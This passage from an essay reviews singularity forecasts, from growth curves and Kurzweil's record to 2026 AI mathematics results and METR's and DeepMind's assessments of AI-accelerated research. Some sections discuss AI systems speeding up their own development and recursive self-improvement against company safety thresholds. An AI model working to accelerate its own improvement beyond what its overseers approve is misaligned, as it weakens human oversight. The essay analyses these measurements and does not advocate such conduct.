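They could not tell which curve should replace it. Two exponentials joined together, a slow one followed by a faster one, scored better than the hyperbola in five cases out of six, and Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four, but the differences were too small to decide between them. The choice matters because the joined exponentials imply a single speed-up in the middle of the twentieth century, while the other two curves imply continuing acceleration. *What Next?*, by the computer scientist Jim Gray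 (1999), described separate growth periods, in the first of which, from 1890 to 1960, computing per dollar doubled every seven years. In Kurzweil's recent figures, doubling is no faster than it was in 2001, which also fits a single speed-up better than a continuing one.

Past acceleration doesn't guarantee future acceleration either. *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011) argues that if performance follows a hyperbola, its growth must change character before the date when the curve reaches infinity, because performance can't become infinite. The paper's estimates of that date were too uncertain to use. One possible cause of the change is rising costs. The cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years, and at that rate it would rise about a thousandfold in thirty years.

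An earlier hyperbola described the growth of world population. The version that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960 reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but falling birth rates have kept the population to about 8 billion. In 2026, the more lighthearted *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress and found that only one of the measures curved towards a singularity.

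Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* reported on a later study of 62 technologies by Nagy, Farmer and Jessika Trancik. The study compared Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. According to MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*, the two laws fitted past data equally well. One would expect this if production grew exponentially, because total production would then double at regular intervals.

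The two laws make different predictions when growth in production slows. Suppose a device gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of total production, and that total has been doubling every two years. If a shortage of electricity or buyers stretches the doubling time to four years, Moore's law predicts that the price will keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that it will fall half as fast. Past data therefore don't show how much economic and political limits would slow progress, even for technologies whose prices have fallen very smoothly.

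### Inventions, output and daily life

Computing might have accelerated while the rest of technology slowed. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) counted 7,200 innovations from a history of science and technology, divided them by world population, and concluded that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873. He estimated that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit, beyond which inventions may be possible but are not worth making, and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. *The declining rate of technological innovation* (2005) reports his forecast that the rate would fall to medieval levels by 2024.

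Huebner divides the number of innovations by world population, which grew more than fourfold between 1873 and 2005, so his rate could fall by three-quarters even if the world produced as many innovations each year as before. His figures are better evidence that each person contributes less, as the fall in research productivity also suggests, than that technological progress is slowing.

His counts do agree with other people's. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.865 with those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. But this agreement has the same weakness as the agreement among Kurzweil's fifteen lists. Historians may also leave out recent work until its importance is clear, which would make innovation seem to decline.

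Huebner's other measure was American patents per person. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting*, this rate peaked in 1915, had fallen by half by 1985, and had recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. The recovery continued, and in 2019 American inventors received about 167,000 patents, or roughly 510 per million people, compared with about 430 per million in 1915. Changes in patent law affect these numbers, so they are weak evidence of acceleration, but they are no longer evidence of a decline.

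Economic output gives critics a better case. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon divided the record into three periods:

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1920–1970 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 1970–2014 | 1.6% | 43 years |

Gordon attributes the fast growth of the middle period to inventions such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, which could be introduced only once. Growth picked up between 1994 and 2004, as companies learned to use computers and the internet, and then slowed again. If growth had kept accelerating, the doubling time would have kept getting shorter.

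Output statistics miss a lot, including many improvements in health, as Pictet notes in a document on measuring innovation. Gordon argues that they missed even more in the earlier period, when families got running water and many more of their children survived. If he is right, the missing improvements don't hide a recent acceleration. Over a much longer span, growth did accelerate, from almost nothing before the industrial revolution to around 2% a year. Kurzweil is therefore right that progress accelerated over the past few centuries, but in the United States output growth had stopped accelerating by about 1970.

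In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) made a similar case from his family's history. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the information age and the contraceptive pill, but otherwise less change than she had.

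How much less progress there has been depends on the measure. American infant mortality fell by another 78% between 1960 and 2022, from 26 deaths per 1,000 births to 5.6. That is about the same percentage decline as Nordmann's grandmother saw, but it saved far fewer lives per thousand births because more infants were already surviving. Nordmann was also wrong that deaths from stroke had continued "practically unabated". The age-adjusted American death rate from stroke fell by about three-quarters between 1960 and 2008.

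Choosing examples is as much a problem for him as for Kurzweil. One reader of the essay agreed with him at first, but tried to list the changes since about 1957 and stopped agreeing as the list kept growing. Another noticed that the essay's illustrated timeline showed the light bulb much larger than the computer.

In Foresight Institute's *What Singularity?*, J. Storrs Hall accepted most of Nordmann's description and agreed that a middle-class American family of the 1950s lived about as comfortably as one today. But he blamed opponents of technology for the lack of improvement, since they found it easiest to attack consumer products and subjects that frighten people, such as nuclear power. Science had kept advancing, so he thought a more adventurous country, perhaps China, could turn this "pent-up knowledge" into sudden progress.

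If Hall is right, the slowdown is a delay caused by politics, but his explanation accounts for only part of what happened. Cost and weak demand also held back nuclear power, his own example. China has built reactors quickly, but this has not produced the sudden advance across many technologies that he imagined.

In a follow-up, the Foresight Institute's *ESP*, Hall argued that the same opposition was speeding up computing. He wrote that he could have been tinkering with a flying car, but the obstacles and incentives of the time pushed him towards AI. He gives no figures for how many other engineers made the same choice. If many did, restrictions on aircraft, reactors and drugs slowed most of the changes Gordon and Nordmann were looking for, but sped up computing, the one technology that an intelligence explosion needs.

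## How forecasts of rapid change have turned out

People who chart the past can find patterns more easily than forecasters can, because they already know what happened. A forecast is easy to score if it gives a date and something people can check on that date. Many famous technology forecasts lack one or the other, and sceptics' forecasts are no better in this respect than enthusiasts'.

### The forecasts Treder used as warnings

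Treder's best-known example, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, shows a hotel in orbit and an outpost on the Moon. In 2001, the International Space Station housed three people, and nobody had visited the Moon since 1972. Pan Am, the airline that flies passengers to the film's space station, had gone out of business ten years earlier. Twenty-five years after 2001, neither the hotel nor the outpost has been built.

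But the film also features HAL, a computer that plays chess and holds conversations. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and programs that could talk about almost anything reached the public in 2022, about twenty years late. Treder's example includes one forecast that failed and another that came true after a delay. Clarke and Kubrick were telling a story, and didn't say how likely any of it was.

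Toffler's *Future Shock* gives 2000 as the date for its forecast but doesn't explain how many people would have to suffer from disorientation for the forecast to be correct, or how to measure that disorientation. The programmer Dan Luu, who checked the records of several well-known futurists, found most of Toffler's forecasts too vague to score. Based on the clearer ones, Luu thought Toffler tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop.

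Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Whether he was right depends on what counts as "means". On a strict reading he was wrong, because nobody in 2023 could build a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task. But the AI systems that were settling famous mathematical problems in 2026 are large neural networks trained on huge clusters of chips, and developers already had both in 2023. If such systems become superhuman within a few years, it will be reasonable to say that the means existed by 2023.

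Vinge's wider range, 2005 to 2030, is easier to check. The singularity did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same dates when friends asked whether the world was on schedule, and he deserves credit for not moving the deadline. However, he called the singularity only the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so his forecast would not count as wrong if a nuclear war prevented it.

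Vinge thought one of the best arguments for a singularity was that many kinds of research might lead to it. Besides AI, he listed technology that improves human minds, networks that combine people with computers, and tiny sensors and processors embedded in everything. Since then AI has advanced much faster than the others, so his forecast now depends mostly on AI.

Some forecasts have failed worse than the ones Treder cites. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Both forecasts appear in the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website. The archive classes forecasts as false or open and has no category for those that came true, so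 it can't show how often AI forecasters are right.

### Why Kurzweil scores both 86% and 7%

Kurzweil has made more checkable forecasts than almost anyone else in this debate. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of them and put his accuracy at 86%, counting 115 as having come true and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that they were a year or two out. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that some independent estimates were much lower. Luu checked a Wikipedia list of forecasts that a popular article had cited in support of the 86%, and found 7% of them accurate.

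The 12 near misses explain little of this gap, because Kurzweil would still have scored 78% if they had not been counted as correct. More of the gap comes from differences in which claims people score and how they interpret them.

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. Dictation software was on sale by 2009 and worked fairly well, but nearly everyone still typed, so the forecast might count as partly right on a generous reading but is wrong on a strict one. One reader who checked 31 of his forecasts for 2009 found nine correct (29%) on a generous reading and two (6%) on a strict one.

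Another reader sorted the same 31 forecasts by subject. Kurzweil was right on six of the seven that were purely about what technology could do, but on only about five of the 24 about how people would use it. These are one person's judgements of a short list, but they fit Max More's suggestion that Kurzweil's curves describe invention better than adoption.

A forecaster's score also depends on how the claims are divided up. Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts and three come true, all of them about computers getting smaller, for a score of 30%. Counting those three as a single forecast lowers the score to one out of eight, or 13%, while splitting each of them into three raises it to nine out of 16, or 56%.

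The researcher Stuart Armstrong tried to reduce such effects by recruiting volunteers from the online forum LessWrong and having several people judge the forecasts independently. In 2013 the volunteers found that roughly half of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 had come true, which is quite good for forecasts made ten years ahead. In 2020 a second group judged his forecasts for 2019 from the same book and found more than half of them plainly false. The first group's score for 2009 is probably the fairest of these scores, since Kurzweil had a reputation to protect and Luu judged the Wikipedia list alone.

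Even a fair percentage score doesn't account for how difficult the forecasts were. In Luu's comparison, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's rash claims, while the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%. A percentage also gives equal weight to forecasts about human-level AI and forecasts about computers in jewellery. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson named Kurzweil as one of the few people who had predicted what happened in AI. Aaronson had ignored him because forecasts such as a singularity around 2045 seemed too precise to come from any sound method.

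Near misses are a bigger problem for Kurzweil than for most forecasters, because his whole argument is about timing. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, a prediction that comes true two years late was wrong about computing power by a factor of almost three.

### Computing, medicine, nanotechnology and transport

Kurzweil's record varies greatly between fields:

| Field | Forecast | Outcome |
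|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1990: a computer will beat the world chess champion by 2000 | Right, in 1997 |
| Medicine | 2001: within ten years, life expectancy will rise by more than a year every year | Wrong |
| Nanotechnology | 2005: in the 2020s, machines that build things molecule by molecule will help to end poverty and disease | Open until the end of 2029, but no such machine exists |
| Transport | 1999: by 2009, drivers will relax on long trips while intelligent roads guide their cars | Wrong |

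Kurzweil's medical forecast matters most to his readers because he told them that most of them would probably live to see the singularity. He wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year. Luu found that it was actually adding about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and even less among people who already lived long lives. Much of the gain came from removing causes of early death, each of which can be removed only once.

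American life expectancy rose by less than two years in the next decade. By 2016 Kurzweil expected to reach the same milestone by 2029, 18 years later than he had predicted 15 years earlier.

The predicted advances in nanotechnology have also not happened yet. In December 2026, Sam Altman still listed nanobots and space elevators among the "sci-fi sounding" things that the next AI models might make possible.

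Driverless taxis eventually arrived, but they don't depend on intelligent roads, and they began on city streets, where Kurzweil had expected ordinary driving to last longest. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), the economist John Quiggin observed that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier and often travelled more slowly. He complained that believers in the singularity replied that slow cars wouldn't matter once people could upload their minds and send them anywhere at the speed of light. That reply defends a failed forecast about transport by relying on mind uploading, which is a far more ambitious forecast.

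Kurzweil was also wrong about computing's energy use. In 1990 he wrote that chips used "insignificant amounts of electricity", but data centres now use about as much as France.

Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by expecting growth to accelerate in nearly every field. Kurzweil took little interest in what drove each curve, although chip engineers already knew around 2000 that their fastest gains were temporary. The successful forecasters in Luu's comparison tended to know one subject thoroughly and to learn from their mistakes. That finding is less reliable than the failed futurists' low scores, because Luu took the futurists from an existing list but picked the successful forecasters from memory.

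### What AI could do by late 2026

Advances in AI have improved Kurzweil's record since most of these people scored it. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, on which the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. That is an enormous rise in under two years, although the comparison favors the newer model a little, because it could use tools and because the exam's makers had removed questions that the models of the time could answer.

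The results in mathematics are more impressive because nobody knew the answers beforehand. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they would be by chance. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

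Volunteers verified the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the formal statement of the problem, and that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers confirmed that the proof was valid.

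By then AI had produced several major results. In July a counterexample found with AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebra. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On 6 October it published 372 mathematical results at once, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove for as long as he had known her.

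Even experts could no longer predict how fast AI would advance. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalled being asked at dinner whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and woke up the next morning to the news that AI had produced one.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that since the late 1970s mathematicians had seen proving this as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

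Proofs and exam answers are easier to check than most work and involve no physical tasks, so AI's success with them doesn't settle whether it will be able to do everything a person can do by 2029, as Kurzweil forecast. Many computer scientists thought the forecast absurd in 2005, but with three years left, it now looks possible.

### The sceptics' record

A sceptic can be very accurate by predicting that nothing will happen. Someone who predicted every year from 1950 that no computer would beat the world chess champion that year would have been right 47 times before being wrong in 1997, an accuracy of 98%. But the forecasts would have been useless to anyone who wanted to know when a computer would win.

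Treder's statement in June 2010 that transformative technologies were not going to arrive "any time soon" has this weakness and also lacks a date, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil gave dates that readers could check. Treder was right if "soon" meant five years, but if it meant sixteen, he was right about nanotechnology and wrong about AI.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to learn anything further. They thought that software as intelligent as a person would require a deep understanding of the human mind, and that this would take a very long time. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

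Nobody can fully judge Allen and Greaves's date until 2100, but they were wrong that AI had to wait for a theory of the mind. Developers got better results without one by training larger networks on more data. Allen and Greaves were right that understanding would come slowly. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson writes that researchers still don't understand why this approach works in enough detail to predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

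Aaronson's 2008 forecast, in *The Singularity Is Far*, was much bolder than Treder's. He was not convinced that a singularity would come before 2045, or even before 2300. If forced to guess, he wrote, he would say that human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia" of work, though he allowed for surprises. His main argument came from his own field, where researchers facing an impossible problem look for an easier one they would have to solve first. He saw many such problems between the AI of 2008 and human-level AI, and nobody knew how to solve them.

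Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He noted that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off, or impossible, when they were five years off. Yudkowsky's argument was the better one, and it applies equally to confident forecasts that AI is near. Aaronson has since accepted most of it. He says that even with hindsight he knows of no principle that would have let him predict what happened, and that he changed his mind when he saw the evidence during the pandemic.

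His doubts about other fields have proved more accurate. In 2008 he also wrote that progress in transport and energy seemed to have slowed. Planes are no faster today, although solar power has since become far cheaper.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence, but Deep Blue disproved this. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that the language model GPT-3 was clueless. A year later, he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected machines to surpass people soon. One person's change of mind is weak evidence about the future, but his carries some weight because he had spent decades thinking about how minds work and had reason to defend his earlier view.

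AI researchers as a group were less pessimistic than Aaronson had been. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace asked 352 of them when AI would be able to do various tasks. Their median forecast for writing a high-school essay was 2026, but chatbots could do it by the end of 2022. Their median forecast for proving new theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals was around 2060, which was more than thirty years too late, although the survey's task also required AI to choose the theorems.

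Some sceptics have dismissed forecasts of rapid change too early. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. When Kokotajlo moved his expected date for human-level AI past the end of the decade, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the revision as confirmation of his own doubts. But by November 2026 Kokotajlo's group again expected an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, according to *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026). Such revisions can show that a forecast is shaky, but it can't be proved wrong until its date has passed.

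Quiggin (2026), still doubtful, compared superhuman AI with fusion power in *The Singularity has been postponed* and put it 20 years away. The following month, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) offered something closer to a test. If superintelligent machines become a reality, AI should grow until it takes over the economy. If AI is like earlier technologies, it will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave many others much as they were. Quiggin thought the second outcome slightly more plausible but admitted no one could be sure.

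### Has the singularity already begun?

Several prominent people said in 2026 that the singularity had started, but they meant different things by the word. The three best known all help run companies that develop AI, so they have a commercial reason to make AI sound momentous.

Altman has been inconsistent. In a podcast interview in July, covered in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said the singularity had arrived. 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that he thought scientists had become two to three times as productive. That would be a remarkable gain, but it falls far short of machines that surpass humans.

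*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in December Altman said the world was "on the eve of the singularity". He was looking ahead to models that could invent things no one could have invented before, and to AI that builds better versions of itself. He wasn't confident that this self-improvement would go well, and wanted AI companies to agree on limits to it. About four months earlier he had placed the singularity in the present, but he was describing a different event then.

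Elon Musk used the word "singularity" for two unrelated things on 22 November, according to a news item posted on an internet forum (srmanuel, 2026, *Welcome to the Singularity*). He wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claim that the latest version of Tesla's driving software was 25 times safer, and he told another user that superintelligence had unequivocally arrived. Safer driving software isn't a singularity in any of the usual senses, though it would save lives. Musk's record on driving software also calls for caution, since he predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

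In a lecture to economists and bankers in Bangkok on 17 October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark defined the singularity as a period when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He thought 2026 had provided convincing evidence that it had begun, including mathematical results, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI could operate remotely. He also reported that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

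Clark's claim is partly a forecast, since he expects science as a whole to speed up in the coming years. His evidence is strongest for mathematics and software. In medicine he could cite drugs that AI had largely designed, but they were still in trials. If he is right, research productivity, which has been falling for decades, should also start to rise in fields that depend on laboratories and patients.

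The singularity as Kurzweil defines it hasn't happened. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, and nobody has done anything like this.

Aaronson, who has no AI company to promote, wrote in September that the singularity had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed" (quoted in Tabarrok 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). He still unloaded his own dishwasher, but he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. As a test, he asked whether the news of the past few weeks, sent back twenty years, would look like the beginning of an AI singularity, and he thought it would.

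The test is a good way to keep people from changing the criteria later, and Aaronson would probably have agreed in 2006. But it measures how astonished people would have been, not how much their lives have changed. The smartphone would also have astonished people in 1994, as Kevin Kelly observed, but hardly anyone calls it a singularity.

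## Do the limits slow AI itself or only its effects?

By late 2026 AI was proving famous theorems, yet most people's working days had changed far less. The difference has two possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts.

The *general-friction hypothesis* is that costs, scarce ideas and slow tests hold back invention as well as diffusion, the spread of a technology into general use. AI research would then behave like other research. More money and people would keep it going, and AI tools would help, but it would never speed itself up for long. The *two-speed hypothesis* is that AI accelerates its own development while hospitals, governments and companies change about as slowly as they always have.

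| | General friction | Two speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Follows spending on chips and researchers | Rises even if spending grows no faster |
| Effect of an investment slump | Progress slows with the spending | Progress slows less, because AI does much of the research |
| Gap between what AI can do and what people use it for | Stays about the same | Widens |
| National productivity over the next few years | Rises slowly | Rises slowly |

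The last row causes most of the confusion. Both hypotheses predict weak productivity growth, so it can't settle which is right, though sceptics often cite it as evidence that AI is not accelerating. It is evidence only against the view that adoption keeps pace with invention, which Kurzweil expressed when he told Max More that adoption was speeding up too.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest recent case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, meaning that people will absorb it over decades and stay in charge of it. They don't mean that AI will be unimportant, since *AI as Normal Technology* calls electricity "transformative."

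They separate inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting those products. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the stages with programming. The large language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is a product based on it. In early adoption, people use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation comes last, when people change what they do in response to the technology, perhaps by having software made to order for each user. A better model can appear within months, but it speeds up only the first of these stages.

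Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because the machines were still laid out for the old drive shafts. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt factories around the flow of work and retrained their staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor had already spotted the problem. Hospitals that want to avoid such mistakes have to test each tool on their own patients, which takes time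 however good the tool is.

In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Benchmarks don't measure many of the tasks that make up a job. A model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job, much of which consists of dealing with clients, courts and missing documents. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect benchmark scores to rise much faster than AI's economic value.

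*Economic, Environmental, Ethical and Political Limits to the Technological Singularity* also argues that some limits slow the development of AI itself, because AI has to learn some skills from experience in the real world. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, had to put a few cars on the road, collect data and make the cars safer before adding more. This need for experience would slow progress in driving, surgery or negotiation, but much less in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of attempts.

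The comparison with electricity may exaggerate the delay because AI, unlike an electric motor, can help a company reorganise around it by rewriting software, drafting new procedures and training staff. It still can't make a regulator approve a drug or a board accept a reorganisation. AI should therefore shorten delays caused by a shortage of skilled work more than delays caused by a need for permission or trust.

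Narayanan and Kapoor infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies, and conclude that it is normal. The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that something unprecedented could also start gradually. The objection is sound, but oliviahelens also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The two sides disagree more about what happens once machines can do nearly everything people can.

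In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion, on where they agreed. Both sides thought AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do almost all human cognitive work, and that it would stop being normal if it reached that point soon. They also expected most existing benchmarks to reach their maximum scores within a few years. Rising test scores and slow adoption therefore can't settle their disagreement, which depends on whether AI can take over the research that improves AI, and how soon.

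### Why people read the same history differently

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that such disputes rest less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology has changed in the past. They contrast "transformationalists", who think advanced AI will remake society, with "skeptics", who doubt it. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he regards the outcome as inevitable. Nick Bostrom has taken the weaker position that it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

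They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people should predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. Someone looking five years ahead sees hospitals and courts that will barely change, while someone looking a century ahead can treat the delay these institutions cause as brief. The two might agree about every fact in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

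The choice of historical record matters just as much, because each forecaster's chosen record supports their forecast. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the repeated doubling of coal output. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that the curve would go straight up to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil did something similar with computer chips, extending their curve back to the Big Bang. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer electricity, which transformed the economy without any such break.

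Fisher and Severini conclude that people without technical training should have more say in forecasts about AI. That is reasonable for questions about courts or employers, since a hospital manager may know more about adoption than a programmer. They also warn that belief in a coming transformation pressures companies and countries to achieve it first. Their argument still leaves room to measure whether one company's models are improving faster than they were two years ago, since that does not depend on a philosophy of history.

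### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on that question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the eleven weeks METR's staff spent at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal.

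The main measure was an index that puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR compared how fast the index had risen before and after October 2025:

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

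METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times the old one. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). General friction implies that progress follows spending, so an acceleration with some other cause favours the two-speed hypothesis.

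However, part of the acceleration may have an older cause, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already compared eight possible curves for each of four measures of AI progress, fitting each curve to early results and checking how well it predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. For those three, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which had improved two to three times as fast.

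People invented reasoning models, so progress can speed up sharply without AI doing the research. METR's earlier period begins before the first reasoning models came out in 2024, and those slower months lower the average against which METR measured the new pace. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate could be too high.

The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and reward. The fourth, which allowed models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it, but the contrast suggests that progress has sped up most in the kinds of work that developers train models to do.

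Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need this information to judge whether the acceleration can continue. METR did report finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

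The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. One reason for the low forecasts is that outsiders see only released models. Including models that Anthropic was using internally raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

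Anthropic's statements changed over the autumn. In August it told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

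The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't confirm METR's figure.

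### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report that found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal index of AI ability had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The new model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and its own greater investment.

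Programming got much easier, but progress still depended on resources, as we would expect from general friction. However, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

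A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a technical assessment, and an executive has reason to make the company sound advanced. But both statements could be true. Suppose the next improvement takes twice as much research as the last one, and AI lets the same staff do twice as much research. The index then keeps rising at the old pace, when without AI it would have slowed. AI would be a major factor in the gains even though progress had not accelerated.

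The two companies' results are hard to combine for the same reason. AI might be doing a similar amount of work at both, but DeepMind may have faced harder problems or Anthropic may have started from a slower period. METR's estimate of 1.4 times for all developers lies between the two companies' results.

### What AI can't yet do alone

AI can speed up a laboratory without being able to run one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test the harder task of running one. Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training technique and compared the results with a method that humans had devised, taken from a recent paper the models had never seen. In that method, an AI model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

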